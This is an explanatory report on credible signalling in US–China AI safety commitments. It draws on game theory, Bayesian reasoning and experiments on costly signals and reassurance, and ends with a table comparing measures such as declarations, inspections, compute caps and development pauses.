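# Reciprocal responses and credible signalling in international AI safety commitments

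## Why a rival's promise about AI safety is hard to believe

Governments that compete over artificial intelligence (AI) have begun to make promises to each other about its safety, and each has to decide how far to believe the other. On 20 November 2026, after meeting President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, President Donald Trump said that the United States and China would draw up "joint guardrails" for AI. He gave no details, as KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted. An American rule that took effect the day before his announcement requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

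An official in Beijing could see the guardrails as a sign that Washington has grown afraid of the technology, or as cover for a lead that the chip rule protects. Officials in Washington have much the same doubt about Xi's statement that AI must stay under human control, which CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* took from Chinese readouts. Scholars of international relations studied this kind of problem for decades before AI, mostly in relation to weapons, and research on AI rivalry borrows their tools.

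Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A safety commitment is a state's stated or enacted undertaking to limit, test or disclose such systems, or to keep them under human control. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could reassure adversaries who fear its AI. They call a commitment credible when adversaries believe that the state will uphold it. Credibility in this sense does not depend on sincerity, since adversaries can doubt a sincere promise or believe a false one.

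### Four kinds of undertaking

News reports use "agreed" for commitments of very different strength. The weakest is a declaration, which states a view or an intention but obliges nobody to do anything in particular. Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union signed one in Seoul in 2024, affirming a shared intent to guide AI towards good uses. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) notes that it involved no joint effort to act on that intent. The understanding that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen on human involvement in military decisions also counts as a declaration, although American officials called it an agreement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that it did not appear in any written statement after the talks.

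A unilateral measure changes what a state does, whether or not others follow. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of Permissive Action Links, devices that prevent unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. In the early 1960s the United States shared its basic designs for these devices with the Soviet Union. The United States benefited from safer Soviet weapons, and the early designs were simple enough to explain without revealing secrets.

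A conditional offer takes the form "we will if you will". For instance, a government might offer to cap the computing power its companies use to train a model if its rival adopts the same cap. Such an offer is attractive because neither side has to go first and alone. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper against racing to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), treats this kind of commitment as enough to bring two wary states to cooperate, if the rival believes it. Persuading the rival is the difficult part. The paper concedes that a public statement is a fairly weak way to bind oneself, because a state that breaks it loses little beyond its reputation.

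In a joint agreement, both governments make commitments at the same time. In November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans would keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that the two countries agreed in September 2026 on a channel for handling AI incidents. Each party can observe more of the other's conduct when they work together than when they act separately. Under the nuclear agreement, each government manages its own command system and has to take the other's conduct largely on trust. In an example from Bucknall and colleagues, the American and British AI safety institutes tested models jointly, so each could watch the other work.

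### What each side stands to gain

A simple model shows the source of the distrust. Two states each choose between restraint and racing without first seeing the other's choice. In each cell, the first number is the state's own payoff and the second is its rival's.

| | Rival restrains itself | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State restrains itself** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **State races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

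In this illustrative example, two rival states each choose whether to race or show restraint. If its rival shows restraint, a state gets 5 by racing and 3 by showing restraint. If its rival races, the state gets 1 by racing and 0 by showing restraint. Racing is better either way. The rival faces the same payoffs, so both states race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and in a single round of it a promise is useless. If anything, a state that believes its rival's promise has more to gain by racing, since it gets 5 if it races while the rival keeps its word.

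Much of the opposition to a halt on superintelligence rests on this reasoning. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites a warning by the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The institute noted that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba had announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment.

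If the 5 is lowered to 2 and the other numbers stay the same, a state does better to restrain itself when its rival does, because restraint brings 3 and racing brings 2. If the rival races, racing is still the better reply, bringing 1 rather than 0. Game theorists call this an assurance game (also a stag hunt or a trust dilemma). It has two stable outcomes, mutual restraint and mutual racing. Both states prefer mutual restraint, but they fail to reach it when they doubt each other.

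*The Manhattan Trap* gives a reason to think the lower number is right. A race to superintelligence makes sense only if the winner gets a decisive military advantage. But a technology that powerful would also give the side that is behind a motive to attack before it loses, make a loss of control catastrophic, and give whoever ran the project enormous power at home. On that view, winning against a restrained rival is worth less than neither side building superintelligence.

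In the assurance game, even a state that sincerely prefers mutual restraint should race if it thinks the rival's restraint is less likely than not. Let *p* be the probability that the rival restrains itself. Restraint brings the state 3 if the rival also restrains itself and 0 otherwise, for an average of 3*p*. Racing brings 2 if the rival restrains itself and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1 + *p*. Restraint is therefore at least as good as racing when 3*p* ≥ 1 + *p*, or *p* ≥ 1/2.

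The one-half threshold depends on the payoffs chosen. *The Manhattan Trap* puts mutual restraint at 10, racing against a restrained rival at 2, mutual racing at 1 and lone restraint at 0. With those payoffs, restraint is the better choice once the probability that the rival will also show restraint exceeds one in nine. The more two states gain from mutual restraint, compared with what each loses by restraining alone, the less trust they need. But they always need some, and the paper gives an example in which too little trust leads a frightened government to race. American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if they build it, and a 20% chance that China will build one if they do not. If they regard Chinese dominance as no better than losing control, they build. If they put the chance of China building one below 10%, they hold back, even with the same fears.

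It is disputed whether the United States and China are in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game, and the answer may differ between them. Roussel and colleagues modelled a choice between pausing and racing, assuming that racing carried a 15% risk of catastrophe. They varied the size of the lead, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control and the uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. When leaders fear a rival's victory more than losing control, a race is the only stable outcome. This range of conditions includes the prisoner's dilemma and is widest when the two sides are nearly level. If losing control would do more harm, the contest becomes an assurance game, in which each side prefers to pause if the other does. If the harm would be greater still, pausing is best for each side whatever the other does. In another case, the leader prefers to pause, but the state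 behind sees an opportunity and races. In May 2026, Roussel and colleagues judged the room for a mutual halt to be limited but growing.

The model depends on how costly leaders think a loss of control would be, which outsiders can't look up. Two governments with the same laboratories and chips could be playing different games because only one of their presidents takes the danger seriously.

### Reciprocators and exploiters

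A reciprocator is a state that prefers mutual restraint to a one-sided advantage (the table with the 2). An exploiter is a state that prefers the one-sided advantage (the table with the 5). Each state knows its own type but can only guess the other's.

In *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, a survey of theories of conflict, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024) use "mistrust" to mean uncertainty about an adversary's preferences or capabilities, and "misperception" to mean a faulty view of what the adversary did. They set out the standard model of mistrust, in which a "normal" state has assurance-game payoffs and a "bad" one always takes the hostile action. If either side thinks it sufficiently likely that the other is bad, both take the hostile action, even when both are normal.

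One state's doubt can be enough to make both race. Suppose both are reciprocators, but China thinks there is only a 40% chance that the United States is one. An exploiter would certainly race, so China puts the chance of American restraint at 40% at most. That is below the threshold of one half, so China races. Even if the United States is 90% sure that China is a reciprocator, it will race too if it knows what China believes, because it can then predict that China will race. For both to hold back, each must trust the other and know that the trust is mutual. Even then, both racing remains a stable outcome, because a state that expects the other to race, for whatever reason, does best to race.

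Scholars disagree about how often mistrust leads two well-meaning states into a conflict like this. Andrew Kydd concluded that such conflicts are probably a small share of real conflicts, and a smaller one as information improves. If so, a rival that looks like an exploiter usually is one. Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that this conclusion does not extend to long relationships, where needless conflict can be common even when misperceptions are very rare. A years-long rivalry over AI looks more like their case than like a single round, though neither result rests on data about AI.

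The limited evidence from AI is mostly informed opinion, but it is consistent with a problem of mistrust. In *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust*, Xiao (2026), writing from Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that the American and Chinese governments understand the risks of AI well enough but lack confidence in each other's restraint. Americans increasingly see Chinese AI as a challenge to their whole system, while many in China see American talk of security as a plan for containment. Xiao thinks AI worsens this mistrust because the intentions behind such opaque and fast-moving systems are hard to verify. Mistrust can also provoke the behaviour that each side fears. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) finds that China is not obviously acting, at least in public, as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, but that it may feel compelled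 to try if the idea of a race takes hold.

A state can revise its guess about a rival by watching what the rival does, and Bayes' rule is the method for doing this consistently. The state starts with its prior odds that the rival is a reciprocator rather than an exploiter. It then multiplies those odds by how many times more likely a reciprocator would be than an exploiter to act as the rival did.

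Suppose that 40 of 100 possible rivals are reciprocators and 60 are exploiters, and that 36 of the reciprocators and 54 of the exploiters would publish a declaration that humans must control AI. If a rival publishes one, the chance that it is a reciprocator is 36 in 90, or 40%, the same as before the declaration. If the rival instead does something that 32 of the reciprocators but only 12 of the exploiters would do, the chance rises to 32 in 44, or about 73%, well above the 50% at which restraint becomes worthwhile. Theorists call an act a costly signal if an exploiter would find it more burdensome, or less worthwhile, than a reciprocator would.

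Many sensible proposals reveal little about a rival's intentions, because a rival could benefit from making them whether or not it meant to comply. When Trump said in September 2026 that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", he argued that China wanted to stop American progress because America was ahead, according to CBS News. He may have been wrong about China's motives, but a state that is behind gains from a general slowdown whether or not it intends to keep to it, so its call for one is weak evidence of what it wants. The same is true when the leading state proposes a freeze, since a freeze would preserve its lead. Hostile acts can be just as ambiguous, because an American government that wanted mutual restraint but distrusted China could have tightened chip controls as readily as one determined to win.

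### Three questions about one promise

People who say they do or do not "trust" a rival's promise may be judging whether the rival will keep it, whether it reveals what the rival wants, or whether the rival will reciprocate restraint.

A rival can fully keep one promise without revealing whether it would accept other limits. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent insisted that the understanding on military AI had nothing to do with the contest for AI supremacy. If he is right, a rival intent on exploiting the other side could honour the understanding for decades, and that record would be poor evidence of whether it would also slow frontier AI development.

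A promise can be sincere, and reveal a good deal about the leader who makes it, and still fail. Patell and Guest give two reasons. First, preferences change, because governments change and because power may alter the people who hold it. Second, the balance of power changes, so a penalty large enough to hold a state to its word today may look trivial once AI has made that state far stronger. Information about present motives solves neither problem; the state would have to change its own future incentives or options. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", an assurance that covers only their time in office. Trump's party had just lost both houses of Congress, and an analyst who spoke to CNA thought he was now less able to deliver what he had promised.

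Whether a rival will answer restraint with restraint depends on more than its preferences. A state that would rather exploit the other side's restraint may still reciprocate if the contest goes on long enough and the other side follows a strategy such as tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the rival's last move. A state that would rather reciprocate may not, because it doubts the state that moved first. According to Xiao, Western governments tend to expect trust to grow out of rules and transparency, whereas Chinese diplomacy more often treats trust as a condition for cooperating at all. A Chinese government could therefore want mutual restraint, believe that an American measure was real, and still wait because it did not yet trust the United States.

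## What makes a signal credible

Cheap talk is a statement that is equally easy to make whether or not it is sincere. An exploiter can promise restraint as easily as a reciprocator can, so if the promise brings any benefit, both will make it. A costly signal burdens an exploiter more than a reciprocator, and it need not burden the reciprocator at all. In *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, Yoder (2026) places the relevant cost on a hypothetical dishonest sender, a state that behaves the same way but has different aims.

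A signal should make a state more confident that its rival is a reciprocator only if reciprocators are more likely than exploiters to send it. Suppose the state puts the chance that its rival is a reciprocator at 0.30, and 90% of reciprocators would send the signal. If 30% of exploiters would also send it, then out of 100 possible rivals, 27 reciprocators and 21 exploiters would send it. On seeing the signal, the state should raise its belief to 27/48, or 0.56, which is above the one-half threshold at which restraint becomes worthwhile in the assurance game. If 80% of exploiters would send it, the number of exploiters sending it rises to 56, and the belief reaches only 27/83, or 0.33. With this prior, the signal is too weak to justify restraint once more than about 39% of exploiters would send it.

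The absence of a signal can be more informative than the signal itself. If 30% of exploiters send the signal, 3 reciprocators and 49 exploiters stay silent, so a state that does not receive an expected signal should lower its belief that the other state is a reciprocator from 0.30 to about 0.06.

The 0.56 figure is also a belief about what the rival wants, and a rival that wants mutual restraint may still race out of fear. If more than one in nine reciprocators would do so, the chance of actual restraint falls back below one half.

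Cheap talk carries information in some settings. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010) examines a case in which Germany conveyed its position to Russia through private, noncommittal diplomatic statements. German leaders staked no reputation at home and bore no explicit cost, so most theories of signalling imply that Russia should have learned nothing. Yoder describes one explanation, based on a model by Trager in which two states bargain over two issues at once. A state that admits it cares less about one issue gives up its chance of getting its way on that issue, which makes its claim on the other more believable. For example, in the 1960s the United States acknowledged that it would back down over Czechoslovakia, which made its commitment to Berlin more credible. But this works only when states want their priorities known, and an exploiter trying to look harmless wants to hide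 them.

### Tying hands, sinking costs and two other ways to pay

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) gives the standard account of how leaders make signals costly. Leaders can tie their hands by creating a cost that they will bear only if they fail to follow through. The usual example is a public pledge that voters would punish the leader for breaking, which theorists call an audience cost. Leaders can also sink costs by incurring them upfront, for instance by mobilising troops.

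In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, but this creates a greater risk of war, because a leader who would suffer for backing down is more likely to fight if the rival stands firm. Fearon acknowledged that real leaders do sometimes bluff and that the model does not explain why. *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (Slantchev, 2005) partly explains it. Mobilisation costs money whatever happens, but it also raises the chance of winning a war, so it both sinks costs and ties hands. Bluffing becomes possible once a model includes both effects.

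Fearon's distinction also applies outside crises. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, uses it to separate two ways institutions might influence states: by creating commitments and by serving as costly signals. A government that joins a treaty may therefore reveal something about its aims even if the treaty binds it weakly.

*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) points out that Fearon's two types of signal differ in when the sender incurs the cost and in whether the cost depends on what the sender does afterwards. Each property has two possible values, so there are four combinations, and the literature had discussed only two of them.

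| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Effect of later conduct on the cost | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | At the time of the signal | None | Building a nuclear base in an allied country |
| Instalment cost | Afterwards, over time | None | Guarding and staffing that base every year |
| Tied-hands cost | Afterwards | The sender pays only if it breaks its word | A public pledge that voters would punish a leader for breaking |
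| Reducible cost | At the time of the signal | The sender recovers some of the cost by following through | Bomb shelters built before a war the sender has threatened to fight |

Most real signals combine several kinds of cost. Instalments can be large, and Quek estimates that maintaining a NATO nuclear base costs about $260 million a year. Unlike sunk costs, however, instalments depend on later governments, which may stop paying. A sender may then need a tied-hands cost to make the instalments believable.

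Reducible costs might explain why some small gestures have worked. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, President John F. Kennedy evacuated the families of American personnel from the base at Guantanamo. Shortly before the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev wrote to propose a settlement, he also received an intelligence report that American hospitals had orders to prepare for casualties. Both steps reduced the losses the United States could expect in a war, though neither made it more likely to win. The hospital report arrived together with news that American forces had gone on high alert, so nobody can tell how much the report alone influenced Khrushchev.

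Quek then tested all four mechanisms on 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Participants read that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. They also learned which kind of cost X bore and how large it was (0, 2 or 10, where 10 meant "extremely costly"). They then rated how likely X was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). The average ratings were as follows.

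| Type of cost | Costless threat | Low-cost threat | High-cost threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied-hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Instalment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

For three of the four mechanisms, a small cost made threats no more credible than no cost. Only reducible costs raised credibility at both the low and high levels. Fearon had suggested that small costs can fail because a sender that could have taken on more and chose not to reveals that it is half-hearted. For instalments, even the difference between the costless and the high-cost threat was too small to rule out chance, which fits the idea that people discount future costs.

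The absolute ratings deserve less weight than the differences within each row. Ratings of a costless threat ranged from 3.11 to 4.45, depending only on how the experiment described the absence of cost. Quek also tested only threats of war, not promises of restraint.

One objection to the theory is that receivers ignore the cost of a signal. In Quek's earlier experiments, senders with more resolve were more likely to sink costs, as the theory implies, but receivers backed down equally often with or without the signal. Those experiments set the cost at 2 out of 10, a level that also made no difference in 2017. So the objection seems right about small costs but weaker against large ones.

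### How large a first gesture has to be

A state that would return cooperation but fears being exploited can reassure a rival with a gesture that is small enough to make safely but large enough that a state planning to exploit the rival would not copy it. Offensive realists, who hold that states can never be sure of each other's intentions and must plan for the worst, think no such gesture exists.

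In Andrew Kydd's model of reassurance, trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation (*Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, 2000). *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) explains why trustworthy states are likely to be more willing. Both types lose equally when a rival takes advantage of them, but only untrustworthy states gain from taking advantage of a rival. An untrustworthy state that holds back therefore gives up an opportunity that a trustworthy state does not want.

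The model has two rounds. In the first, both sides simultaneously decide whether to make a cooperative gesture. Each then sees what the other did, revises its belief, and decides whether to cooperate on a second issue. *α* is the size of the gesture relative to the second issue, so *α* = 0.5 means the gesture matters half as much.

Yoder and Haynes's payoffs for a reciprocator, multiplied by three, match those of the assurance game: 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing against a restrained rival, 1 for mutual racing and 0 for lone restraint. An exploiter's payoffs are the same, except that racing against a restrained rival gives 3 and mutual restraint gives 2. The first-round payoffs are these numbers multiplied by *α*. Suppose again that each side believes there is a 0.30 chance that the other is a reciprocator, and expects reciprocators to make the gesture and exploiters not to.

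An exploiter that makes the gesture to deceive loses *α* in the first round, getting 2*α* instead of 3*α* against a reciprocator and 0 instead of *α* against another exploiter. It has a 0.30 chance of having fooled a reciprocator, who will then restrain itself in the second round. In that case the exploiter gets 3 instead of 1, so the deception gains it 0.30 × 2 = 0.6 on average. If *α* is above 0.6, the exploiter loses more than it gains by deceiving.

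A reciprocator gains from the gesture on average as long as *α* is below 1.5. The rival is also a reciprocator with probability 0.30, and the gesture then brings an extra *α* in the first round and an extra 2 in the second. With probability 0.70 the rival is an exploiter, and the gesture loses *α*. The average gain is therefore 0.30(*α* + 2) − 0.70*α*, or 0.6 − 0.4*α*.

Any gesture worth between 0.6 and 1.5 times the later matter therefore separates reciprocators from exploiters. Only reciprocators make it, so each side then knows the other's type. If the prior probability *t* that the rival is a reciprocator is below one half, such gestures range from 2*t* to 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*) times the later matter.

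| Prior belief that the rival is a reciprocator | Smallest gesture that deters exploiters | Largest gesture that reciprocators will risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 0.30 | 0.60 | 1.50 |
| 0.40 | 0.80 | 4.00 |

Kydd drew an optimistic conclusion from results of this kind, which is that some gesture will work however little two reciprocators trust each other, and with less trust they need only start smaller. But the table also shows that the range of workable gestures narrows as trust falls, so the states that most need such a gesture are the least likely to find one. At a prior of 0.10, the gesture has to fall between 20% and 25% of the later stakes, and in practice neither government knows the other's prior or payoffs exactly.

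If the gesture is too large, nobody makes it and both sides race. If it is too small, some exploiters make it too, and a reciprocator that responds may be exploited when the stakes are higher. Starting with more trust does not remove that danger, because when the prior is above one half, reciprocators will cooperate in the second round even after an uninformative gesture, so every exploiter has a reason to make a small one.

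### A laboratory test of Kydd's model

Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 participants at Purdue University, nearly all of them undergraduates. A computer paired them at random and told each participant their own type, but only the probability that their partner was a reciprocator (one in three, one in two or two in three). The gesture was worth between 0.2 and 2 times the second-round stakes. After seeing their partner's first move, participants guessed the partner's type, earning 50 cents if they were right, and stated how confident they were. Then they played the second round. The sessions produced 8,046 observations.

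The results matched the theory. Pairs of reciprocators cooperated in the second round most often after medium-sized gestures. Reciprocators were fewer than 60% of the people who made a gesture worth 0.2, but nearly 85% of those who made one worth 2. Participants noticed this difference, since their trust rose more after a larger gesture.

But there was far less cooperation than the theory implies. Rational reciprocators should have cooperated with each other every time under 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and gesture size. Across all levels of trust, cooperation peaked at just over 40%, with a gesture worth 0.6. Even when two partners in three were reciprocators, it peaked at 54%. When only one in three was, 60% to 80% of reciprocator pairs failed to cooperate after medium-sized gestures. Initial mistrust reduced cooperation much more than Kydd had expected.

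Excessive pessimism seems to explain much of the shortfall. Even when making the gesture was the better choice, reciprocators refused 43.4% of the time and earned less as a result. In one high-trust condition, making the gesture earned $0.91 on average, while withholding it earned $0.65. Those who held back also learned less from their partners. A partner's gesture raised their trust by 0.189 on average, compared with 0.254 among those who cooperated, and they guessed their partner's type correctly 65% of the time, compared with 79%.

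The participants were students playing for a dollar a round, so the results may not carry over to a government deciding whether to limit its most capable AI. Yoder and Haynes suspect that officials reason more carefully, in which case reassurance between governments could work better than it did at Purdue. But the students also had advantages that no government has, because they knew the exact odds, the exact payoffs and what their partner had just done. The experiment is stronger evidence that moderate gestures work best than for any particular success rate.

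### Why reassurance is harder than showing resolve

Most research on signalling concerns crises, in which a state tries to show that it will fight rather than give way. Yoder argues that reassurance is harder, although the two look symmetrical. A state in a crisis wants to seem more opposed to its rival than it is, because that wins concessions, while a state offering reassurance wants to seem less opposed, because a frightened rival may arm, form alliances or attack first.

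Signals of resolve and signals of restraint differ mainly in what an honest sender gives up. A leader who really will fight loses nothing by pledging to fight, and troops sent to the front as a signal are useful if war comes. An honest signal of restraint usually does require a sacrifice. A state that cuts its forces becomes more vulnerable to its rival and to everyone else, even if it never meant to attack anybody. A treaty that limits both sides equally is safer to sign, but an exploiter might sign it too. Yoder concludes that an arms control agreement is a credible signal only if it favours the receiver, which leaves the sender vulnerable. Honest states therefore send weak signals, which exploiters can copy.

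Changes in power make signals of good intentions harder to believe. A rising state with hostile aims has good reason to behave well while it is weak, so that nobody tries to stop its rise. In the early 2000s, China was cooperating with institutions led by the United States, but some American observers pointed out that a hostile China would have done the same. Signals of resolve do not have this problem, because a rising state that is willing to fight now will be more willing once it is stronger.

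One remedy that Yoder draws from earlier models is for the declining state to maintain some limited opposition whatever its rival does. A rival that will face opposition anyway has less to gain by pretending to be friendly, so its friendly acts are more informative. In the example with a prior of 0.30, if this opposition halved the exploiter's gain from deception, it would also halve the smallest informative gesture, from 0.6 to 0.3. But an honest rival would also face this opposition.

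A rival may also be unable to tell which interests a signal reflects. China's claims in the South China Sea could reflect an interest in natural resources, regional military power, control of shipping or national identity. The United States would mind some of these motives far more than others, so China has an incentive to cite the harmless ones whatever its real reasons. Nazi Germany similarly presented its aggression in the 1930s as the reunification of ethnic Germans. A state's aims can also be less threatening than they appear. In the late nineteenth century the United States had several disputes with Britain in the Western Hemisphere, but its aims on the questions that mattered most to Britain turned out to be largely compatible with Britain's.

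States often try to threaten and reassure at the same time, and the two can interfere with each other. The threat "stop or I'll shoot", an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, contains a promise not to shoot if the other person stops. If the other person doesn't believe the promise, they have no reason to stop, because they expect to be shot either way. Similarly, a government that threatens export controls unless its rival slows down must also convince the rival that the controls will end if it complies.

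Tying hands can weaken a rival's belief that it will be left alone if it complies. A president who has told voters that only pressure will contain a dangerous enemy has made the threat more credible, but will lose political support by lifting the pressure later. The speech is also evidence of hostility, which a state offering reassurance is trying to disprove. In Yoder's terms, a state that wants to coerce a rival into cooperating has to seem hostile enough to punish defiance and friendly enough to leave a compliant rival alone.

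### Whether anyone punishes a broken assurance

If voters or foreign governments reliably punished leaders for breaking promises of restraint, an honest leader could make a binding promise without giving anything up. Yoder doubts that many leaders have this option. Voters who distrust a rival are unlikely to punish a president for withdrawing a concession to it. Allies might do so if the broken promise made them fear for their own agreements, they disliked the change of policy, and they had other partners available. Kydd once suggested that a leader could publicly embrace a pacifist ideology, but this would also constrain the leader in dealing with third parties that don't share it.

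In an experiment, Levy and colleagues found that Americans disapproved more of a president who promised to stay out of a conflict and then went in, but Takei and Paolino repeated the study in 2023 and did not find the effect.

In *International Reputation Costs and Assurances*, Takei (2025) tested instead whether foreign observers punish broken commitments, using preregistered hypotheses and a sample of 1,515 American adults. Participants read that either China or Japan would announce a massive military build-up in the 2030s. Half also read that the build-up broke the country's earlier commitment to peace or military restraint. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 4, how likely they would be to believe that country's future commitments. Because the build-up was the same in both versions, any difference in the ratings came from the broken commitment.

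Learning of the broken promise lowered China's rating by 0.40 points and the share of people likely to believe China by 18 percentage points. It lowered Japan's rating from 3.07 to 2.91 and the share likely to believe Japan by 5 percentage points, though the 5-point drop was not statistically significant. Takei attributes the gap to people's tendency to blame an ally's bad behaviour on circumstances and a rival's on its character.

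The damage was also narrow. For both China and Japan, Takei asked about support for the new policy, willingness to work with the government, trust in the government, and trust in its citizens. Only three of these eight comparisons showed a significant loss, and participants were still willing to work with a government whose word they doubted. China did not suffer more than Japan on any of the four measures.

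According to the results, a rival has more credibility to lose than an ally does, which gives it some reason to keep its promises. Takei leaves open whether foreseeing that loss makes anyone believe the promise. The experiment also does not show how Chinese observers would judge a broken American promise.

The historical record also gives reason to doubt the theory. Quek cites historian Marc Trachtenberg's study of a dozen great-power crises, which found little evidence that audience costs played an important part in any of them. Defenders of the theory reply that leaders who expect a heavy penalty avoid making pledges they might break, so historians rarely see the penalty imposed. This is a fair point, but it makes the theory hard to test.

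Reiter (2025) raises a more basic objection in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*. Reiter argues that states, during the Cold War and since, avoid tying their hands at all and deliberately keep their commitments flexible because they want to stay out of the wrong war. Reiter's evidence is about threats to fight, but a government that promises to restrain its AI development has a similar motive, since it will want to be free to resume if the other side cheats. The usual reply, that leaders can gain credibility by closing off their options, assumes that they are willing to do so. Quek's reducible and instalment costs partly avoid this problem, since neither requires a leader to make retreat impossible.

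### Which Chinese signals reassured Americans

In *The Elusive Consensus*, Lin and Ralston (2026) report a rare test of reassurance on people who have made foreign policy. In December 2022 they surveyed 1,270 American experts and 1,931 members of the public about the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure projects abroad. The experts were 255 officials from the Bush, Obama and first Trump administrations, 231 think tank researchers, and academics.

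All participants read that China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, had called concerns about the initiative in Africa overstated. One group read nothing more. A second group read that China was waiving and restructuring African debts, which costs it money. A third read that the initiative benefited everyone, including the United States if it chose to take part. A fourth read that it was only fair to let China invest in Africa as Americans did. They all then rated the threat to American interests from 0 to 6.

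The debt relief lowered the threat rating among think tank researchers by 0.50 points. None of the messages reassured the officials, who had rated China 0.82 to 1.07 points more threatening than the other groups had. The appeal to fairness instead raised the threat rating by about 0.23 points among officials and the public. Lin and Ralston suggest that people who do not regard China as an equal hear a claim to equal treatment as a challenge.

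The appeal to mutual benefit fits signalling theory least well. It required no sacrifice from China, yet it lowered the rating by about 0.53 points among Republican experts, security experts and East Asia experts, roughly as much as debt relief did among the think tank researchers. Perhaps a reminder of shared interests changes how people see the situation without giving them information about the sender. However, these subgroup results are less secure than a comparison of whole samples. The finding about officials also needs caution because, if the survey divided them evenly, only about 64 read each message, and it could have missed a modest effect.

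Some scholars take the officials' reaction as a sign that people interpret a rival's motives to fit their existing beliefs, so no signal can persuade those who matter most. Lin and Ralston respond that the think tank researchers did change their minds, even though critics have described their profession as an echo chamber on China.

Another answer is that, under Bayes' rule, an official who doubts a rival should be harder to convince even if they weigh the evidence perfectly. The signal that 90% of reciprocators and 30% of exploiters would send moves an analyst who starts at 0.30 to 0.56, which is enough for restraint, but it moves an official who starts at 0.10 only to 0.25. A second, equally strong signal would bring that official to 0.50, and a third to 0.75. An official who still hadn't moved after the third would be showing the kind of pessimism that Yoder and Haynes found in their laboratory.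 This calculation assumes that an exploiter who sent one signal is no more likely than other exploiters to send the next, but an exploiter that is biding its time would send all three.

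## What different AI safety commitments reveal

Few governments design AI safety measures as messages to a rival, but rivals still study them for clues. *Decoding Intentions* (2023) was the first systematic attempt to sort such measures by what the sender gives up or stands to lose. Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner wrote it for CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University.

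AI safety commitments can be sorted by Quek's four kinds of cost. Public commitments, votes in international bodies and promises to test models tie a government's hands. Licensing rules and large investments in testing facilities are sunk costs. Instalment costs include continued verification of AI systems and regular accounts of how data centres use their chips. Investment in interpretable models, whose inner workings people can examine, is a reducible cost, because the sender may recover some of the investment later, depending on its own actions.

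The brief has three case studies: military AI, Washington's promotion of "democratic AI" that respects human rights and privacy, and companies' releases of language models. By promoting democratic AI, the United States risks charges of hypocrisy and a rift with partners who do not share its values. Those risks are real, but Beijing can infer very little from them about whether Washington would give up a military advantage.

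CSET defines a costly signal as one whose sender would lose something by backing down, a definition that fits tied hands better than sunk costs. A larger problem is that exploiters may be just as willing to fund safety work. A state that wanted to dominate its rivals would also want good testing facilities and interpretable models, because it would need AI that follows orders. Patell and Guest make a similar point about research into making models follow their written rules. Developers and governments want that research anyway, so funding it reveals little unless the funding comes with a public promise of restraint.

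### Seven measures compared

For each measure, the table shows separately what a reciprocator gives up and what more an exploiter would have to give up. The entries are inferences from signalling theory and from how each measure works, since nobody has measured how governments react to most of these measures.

| Measure | Cost to a reciprocator | Extra cost to an exploiter | What a rival can observe | Time needed to reverse it | What it reveals |
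|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration of human control | Almost none | Almost none | The words | None | Very little |
| Incident notification channel | Staff, some embarrassment | Small, since it can stay silent | Messages; silence only if the rival finds the incident itself | None | Little at signing, more with each awkward report |
| Published safety evaluations | Staff time, some technical secrets | Moderate, if it has dangerous abilities to hide | Results for the models and tests the developer chose | Until the next release | Some care about safety, little about restraint |
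| Binding domestic law | Compliance, slower releases | Small, if the state exempts its own projects | The text and public enforcement | Months or years, less if officials can grant waivers | Control over companies |
| Outside inspectors in laboratories | Secrets, some delay | High at inspected sites | Whatever the inspectors may report | Days, but expelling them is conspicuous | A good deal about those sites |
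| Declared or capped computing power | Site locations; slower progress if the cap bites | High, if the cap bites and hidden sites are hard to build | Large sites and chip purchases | Days for a cap; a declaration cannot be undone | Much, if the cap is below planned use |
| Pause in frontier development | Lost progress and revenue | Highest, since it gives up the advantage it wants | Missing releases, but not secret training | Days | Most of all, if the rival can check it and the sender could have continued |

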